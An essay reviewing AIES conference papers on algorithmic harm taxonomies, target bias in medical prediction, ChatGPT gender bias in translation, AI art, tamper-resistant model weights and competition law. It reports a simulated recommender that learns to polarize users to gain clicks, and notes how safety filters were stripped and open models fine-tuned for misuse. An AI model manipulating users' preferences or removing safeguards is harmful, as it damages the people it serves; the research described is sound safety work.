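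They built the list with a scoping review, which maps what researchers have written on a broad topic, regardless of study design. A search of ACM's database for phrases such as "algorithmic harm" and "representational harm" produced 85 articles. They found 125 more through citations and searches of other organizations' publications, then dropped 38 that were off topic or not available in full, leaving 172. They labeled every kind of harm these works described, then merged and grouped the labels over several rounds into five classes.

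Voice technology comes up repeatedly in the review and is a good system to sort. The examples below come from the review, except the one about recording, which applies the review's definition of a privacy violation.

| Class | What it covers | Example from voice technology |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Inputs or outputs that repeat unjust beliefs about social groups, for instance by stereotyping or erasing them | Digital assistants reflect the belief that women are submissive |
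| Allocative | Loss of opportunities or money, especially for groups that are already disadvantaged | Software that mishears an applicant's video costs them a job |
| Quality-of-service | Worse performance for some groups, which costs them effort, benefits or a sense of belonging | People change how they speak so that the software will understand them |
| Interpersonal | Damage to relations between people, or to someone's control over their life, safety, health or privacy | An assistant records people who never agreed to it |
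| Societal | Large-scale damage to information, culture, politics, the economy or the environment | Transcription errors get into court records |

One study in the review found that speech recognition made about 35 errors per hundred words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. A toolkit could measure that gap. The taxonomy then helps users ask how the gap affects people, which depends on whether they are playing music, applying for a job or testifying in court. Several classes can apply at once, and the authors don't want users to treat them as separate.

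Some of the classes are more settled than others. The first three each came from 10 to 14 labels, and two of them, representational and allocative harm, had been standard terms in machine learning since about 2017. The interpersonal class came from 66 labels and the societal class from 68. These two classes cover stalking through a connected car, a fatal collision, election interference and electronic waste, so knowing that a harm is "societal" doesn't help an engineer much in preventing it.

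### Is there a place for catastrophe?

The taxonomy has no class for catastrophic harm. Some related terms appear, but with other meanings. "Existential harm" refers to portraying people in overly reductive terms, and "loss of control" happens to a person whom an algorithm profiles or manipulates, not to humanity as a whole. The societal class comes closest, since it includes weapons of war, the erosion of democracy and sudden crashes in financial markets.

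The taxonomy sorts harms by kind and has no scale for their size or permanence, the qualities that concern people who warn of extinction. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic, the deaths would count as "diminished health and well-being", the same heading as a single traffic death.

The method made this outcome likely. Shelby and colleagues define harms as "adverse lived experiences" that result from a system's use, a definition that fits harms that have already happened much better than predicted ones. Their search phrases also favored researchers who write about "harm", while those who study powerful future systems more often write about "risk", "safety" or "alignment". The review does cite a 2019 article about connecting near-term and long-term concerns over AI, but in a discussion of financial losses and unemployment.

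The missing class is weak evidence that the authors thought catastrophe unlikely. It is better evidence that the two literatures used different terms and rarely overlapped, as Kasirzadeh also complained on the panel. Her later idea of accumulative risk would give the societal class a larger role, because smaller damage to information, politics and the economy might add up there.

Shelby and colleagues also warn that their sources are mostly Western and in English, and that any fixed list can limit what harms its users imagine. They don't want anyone to treat theirs as final or use it to calculate a system's total harm. None of the five classes would lead a company checking a powerful model to ask whether the model could escape its operators' control.

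## What the other papers studied, from fairness to generative AI and alignment

The three honored papers were among the 68 that AIES accepted. One of them had only a poster, and another, by Etye Steinberg, does not appear in the program guide.

The table groups all 68 papers by the wording of their titles. A title that fits several groups counts only in the first, so a paper on bias in image generators counts under generative images, not fairness.

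| Group | Titles | What the titles mention |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and advanced AI | 5 | Alignment, moral agents, manipulation of users, misuse of foundation models, future AI development |
| Language models and translation | 5 | ChatGPT, biased associations, AI-written articles |
| Generative images and audio | 7 | AI art, text-to-image models, credit for AI output |
| Health | 4 | Medical datasets, intensive care, long-term illness |
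| Fairness and bias | 21 | Face recognition, hiring, rankings, noisy data about groups |
| Explanation | 7 | Reasons for a model's decision, or what a person could change to get a different one |
| Governance, law and professional practice | 9 | Government agencies, incident records, the jobs of AI ethicists |
| Other | 10 | Hate speech, voice assistants, police robots, climate campaigns |

Fairness is the largest subject. Five titles in the other groups also mention bias or fairness, which brings the total to 26, more than a third of the list. The first group is the most loosely defined, and another reader might well move a paper or two out of it. One title mentions ChatGPT, one mentions alignment, and none mentions catastrophic or existential risk.

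Titles are a poor guide to what papers discuss, though. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) has neither "safety" nor "alignment" in its title, but its keywords include both "AI Safety" and "Value Alignment".

### Predicting the wrong thing about pneumonia

Most fairness measures compare a model's results across groups. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) describes a fault that these comparisons can miss.

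His main example dates from 1995, when Rich Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, was on a team building software to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The team trained a neural network on past patients' records, including who had died. It worked well. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the one who died about 86% of the time. But a more readable program, trained on the same records, learned the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Doctors explained that this was probably because they knew asthmatics were in danger and often sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked.

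Some invented numbers show the problem:

| | Patients with asthma | Patients without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death with ordinary care | 20% | 10% |
| Risk of death with intensive care | 5% | 4% |
| Care they normally get | Intensive | Ordinary |
| Death rate in the records | 5% | 10% |

A model that matched these records perfectly would rate asthmatics as the safer group. If a hospital then gave them ordinary care, their death rate would rise from 5% to 20%. They need the intensive care beds most, since intensive care prevents 15 deaths per hundred asthmatics and only 6 per hundred other patients.

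The doctors wanted to know who would die if everyone got the same care, but the records showed who died when patients got different care. Tal calls this mismatch target specification bias. The death counts were correct, and more records from the same hospital would only have confirmed the 5%. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Tal adds that the bias tends to grow stronger as the data improve, because the effect in the data is real.

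Here the mismatch arose because doctors did their job properly, but it can also come from injustice. US doctors typically diagnose skin cancer in Black patients at a later stage, so a dataset of reliable biopsy results may contain too few of their early cancers. A model that reproduces those results then predicts who is diagnosed with cancer rather than who has it, which is what the doctor wants to know.

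Tal's remedy comes from metrology, the science of measurement. The official definition of the second assumes a cesium atom that nothing disturbs, which no laboratory can provide. Metrologists therefore estimate how far each atomic clock departs from the ideal. For instance, they vary the density of the atoms and calculate how the clock would behave at zero density. Tal wants developers of medical models to similarly specify which imaginary situation the doctor cares about, estimate how far the records depart from it, and report the model's accuracy against that target with a margin of uncertainty. By this definition of accuracy, moving the asthmatics up the list makes the model both fairer and more accurate, although researchers often say that fairness reduces accuracy.

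The clock comparison only goes so far. Physicists agree on what a second is and have an excellent theory of the atom. In a hospital, as Tal acknowledges, patients, doctors and insurers may each want a different thing predicted. It would also be unethical to withhold intensive care from asthmatics to find out whether the 20% is right, so the estimate has to rest on assumptions about treatment that could themselves be wrong. I would still rather see a doubtful estimate of the right quantity than a precise one of the wrong quantity, 

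a doctor might reply, since only the first has any bearing on who should get the bed.

### How ChatGPT translated a pronoun

Bengali pronouns don't distinguish "he" from "she", so a translator into English who knows nothing else about a person has to avoid guessing the person's gender. In *ChatGPT Perpetuates Gender Bias in Machine Translation and Ignores Non-Gendered Pronouns*, Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) tested whether the free version of ChatGPT avoided guessing. They gave it 50 Bengali sentences of the form "They are a doctor", each with a different common occupation, and repeated the test on ten days in fresh sessions. With help from native speakers, they then ran the same test once in each of five other languages with gender-neutral pronouns.

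| Language | "He" | "She" | "He/she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 29 | 11 | 6 |
| Farsi | 39 | 8 | 3 |
| Malay | 38 | 10 | 2 |
| Tagalog | 39 | 9 | 2 |
| Thai | 35 | 13 | 2 |
| Turkish | 39 | 8 | 3 |

The other four Bengali occupations switched pronouns during the first three days and then settled. Across the six languages, ChatGPT used "he" for 219 of 300 occupations (73%). In every language, ChatGPT used "he" for doctors and engineers and "she" for nurses, and it never used "they".

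Ghosh and Caliskan also wrote 64 short Bengali stories about someone who gets up, does something and goes to work. If the person cooked, cleaned or read a book, ChatGPT wrote "she" for all eight occupations, including doctor. With the other activities, the pronoun depended on the occupation. The activity always came before the occupation, so the order may explain part of this, and Ghosh and Caliskan suggest testing the reverse order.

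ChatGPT made a different error when translating into Bengali. It turned the "they" in "They are a doctor" into a plural pronoun every time, which made the sentence ungrammatical. When the English said "he" or "she", it correctly chose the male or female form of words such as "teacher", but it used a more respectful pronoun for men than for women.

The main result is convincing because the source sentences contain no hint of gender. Counting only "they" as correct is a little strict, since "he/she" also avoids assigning a gender, but accepting it would add only 18 correct translations out of 300. Ghosh and Caliskan didn't run the same sentences through Google Translate, which earlier researchers had criticized for the same habit, so we can't tell from their counts whether ChatGPT was better or worse. Their results also cover only the ChatGPT of early 2023. GPT-4 came out while they were writing,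 and they called for someone to repeat the study with it. The models of 2026 may or may not still do this, but the prompts are short enough for any Bengali speaker to try.

### Image generators and the people they learned from

In *AI Art and its Impact on Artists*, Harry Jiang, Timnit Gebru and seven colleagues argue that image generators harm working artists through lost income, damaged reputations, plagiarism and copyright infringement. They define art as a human endeavor linked to culture and experience. An image generator can't be an artist under that definition, however good its pictures are, and it becomes much less convincing to compare one to a young painter who learns by studying others.

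Avijit Ghosh (not the Ghosh of the ChatGPT study) and Fossas had already taken a more hopeful view in *Can There be Art Without an Artist?* (2022). They agree that companies exploit artists by training models on their work without permission, and that profits have moved from the people who make art to the people who own models. But they think responsible deployment could make image generators a new form of art that doesn't displace existing artists.

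If "responsible" means only permission and payment, it would address the complaint about training data but wouldn't stop a publisher from replacing an illustrator with a fully licensed model. The hopeful view therefore also needs a reason to expect clients to keep hiring people.

Later evidence on this is mixed. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) cites research in which generative AI made artists more productive and their work more valuable, but also reports of job cuts at companies such as Netflix and Disney and of illustrators losing work. It describes some employers forcing artists to use AI even though the artists' reputations depend on avoiding it. In *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) studied only verified professionals, because earlier studies had often treated "artists" as a single category.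 They want researchers to help these artists refuse or resist the tools at work. Artists' reports are good evidence of harm, but they can't show how much income the profession as a whole has gained or lost.

### A released model that resists misuse

Once a company releases a model's weights, it can't take them back. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, asked whether the weights themselves could carry some protection. Their worries include governments using a language model to identify dissidents and people using a drug-discovery model to design chemical or biological weapons. This makes it one of the papers on the program most closely related to catastrophic risk.

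They find a gap in each existing defense. Export controls on chips make it harder to train a large model, but hobbyists were already running versions of Meta's leaked LLaMA on laptops. Licenses don't stop people who ignore them. Users could remove the safety filter from the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting a few lines of code, and someone had fine-tuned (further trained) an open language model on posts from the forum 4chan and let it post there.

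Henderson and colleagues therefore aim to make fine-tuning for a harmful task so costly that an attacker might as well start from scratch. Their method repeats two steps:

1. The developer plays the attacker, fine-tuning the model on the harmful task and checking how well it does after each of K rounds.
2. The developer then goes back to the original weights and adjusts them so that the same attack would work less well, while keeping the model good at its intended task.

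If θ stands for the original weights and θₖ for the weights after k rounds of the attack, the method tries to make this quantity small:

L_intended(θ) − (1/K) · [L_harmful(θ₁) + … + L_harmful(θ_K)]

L measures error, so a small total means few errors on the intended task and many on the harmful one, even after the attacker's training. But when the harmful task has only two possible answers, a model that always gives the wrong one is perfectly useful to the attacker, who can reverse its answers. Henderson and colleagues accounted for this by measuring the model's errors only after the simulated attacker had corrected its outputs.

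They tested the method on professional biographies, using BERT-tiny, a very small language model. The intended task was to identify a person's profession, and the "harmful" one was to identify their gender. The researchers first replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their", because otherwise even an untrained model could learn to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples. The attacker then got 50 attempts to find the best fine-tuning settings, and the researchers repeated this search six times.

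The protected model could still identify professions, but it gave the attacker almost no advantage over an untrained model, whatever the amount of data. Simulating 16 rounds of attack was enough, though the real attacker could use up to 1,000. An older method, which removes information about the harmful task without accounting for further training, had no visible effect.

This is a good result for a small test, which covered one tiny model and one pair of tasks. The method requires the developer to know the harmful task in advance and have data for it, which is difficult for weapons because collecting the data is itself dangerous. An attacker with plenty of data could also train a model from scratch. Henderson and colleagues warn against overconfidence and expect attackers to adapt. Similar protections later tried on larger models have often failed once attackers changed how they fine-tuned.

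### Systems that change what people want

Kasirzadeh and Evans study a recommender that learns by trial and error to maximize clicks over time. Such a system may learn to change users' preferences because doing so gets more clicks. They call this user tampering, and say a recommender exploits it if it would have learned to make different recommendations had they not affected the user's preferences.

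In their simulation, a recommender shows a user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The simulation assumes that articles from the opposing side make partisan users more partisan, which some research on social media supports. The recommender learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session finding out each user's politics. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked but which made them more left-wing, and spent the second half collecting their clicks on left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It didn't use this strategy on centrists, because it couldn't polarize them.

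Nobody told the system to polarize anyone, and a crude strategy that wasn't designed to polarize earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarizing effect into the simulation, so the result doesn't measure how often real platforms polarize their users. It does show that a system can learn to manipulate people as a means to an ordinary commercial goal. Morgenstern's work with Dean on drifting tastes concerns much the same danger, but the recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's paper plans several steps ahead and gives up some clicks now to get more later.

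Pamela Robinson's *Action Guidance and AI Alignment* was the only main-track paper with "alignment" in its title. In ethics, a theory offers action guidance if people can use it to decide what to do with the information they have. AIES scheduled Robinson for a lightning talk on Tuesday and a poster on Wednesday. Two of the students' titles also included "alignment".

### Competition law for several possible futures

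Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield asked whether EU competition law could still restrain AI companies if AI became much more powerful. They had outlined the argument in *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under Different AI Development Scenarios*, a 2022 post published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, ran the same post in a debate on "Longtermism and the Law". Longtermism is the view that people should give great moral weight to the distant future, and an announcement of the post recommends that view for debates about AI risk.

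They build their scenarios from six variables:

- how capable AI systems are
- how fast AI develops
- which inputs it needs most
- how the systems work technically
- how many actors develop them
- what kind of actors these are and how they relate to each other

A competition authority has to notice a breach and then remedy it, and each variable can make this easier or harder. An investigation can take years, which is tolerable if the market changes little, but a company whose systems improve dramatically in that time may have a lead that rivals can't close before any ruling. The authority's job is easier if developers depend on a scarce input such as advanced chips, because it can track something physical.

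Hua and Belfield conclude that competition law would remain a strong tool in some scenarios and become much weaker in others. They are fairly optimistic about enforcement, although breaches are difficult to detect and remedy. Their framework mainly helps authorities see which developments to watch for. It doesn't cover how likely each scenario is, so governments can't use it alone to decide how far to rely on competition law.

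EU and UK authorities have since reviewed multiple AI partnerships under their merger rules, including some of the industry's biggest deals, and cleared them all without conditions, according to *Antitrust Enforcement in the Age of AI*, a survey by the law firm Linklaters. The deals may have been harmless. But because they were all cleared, the reviews didn't show whether an authority could make a leading AI company undo something it had already done, which is the harder part of Hua and Belfield's question.
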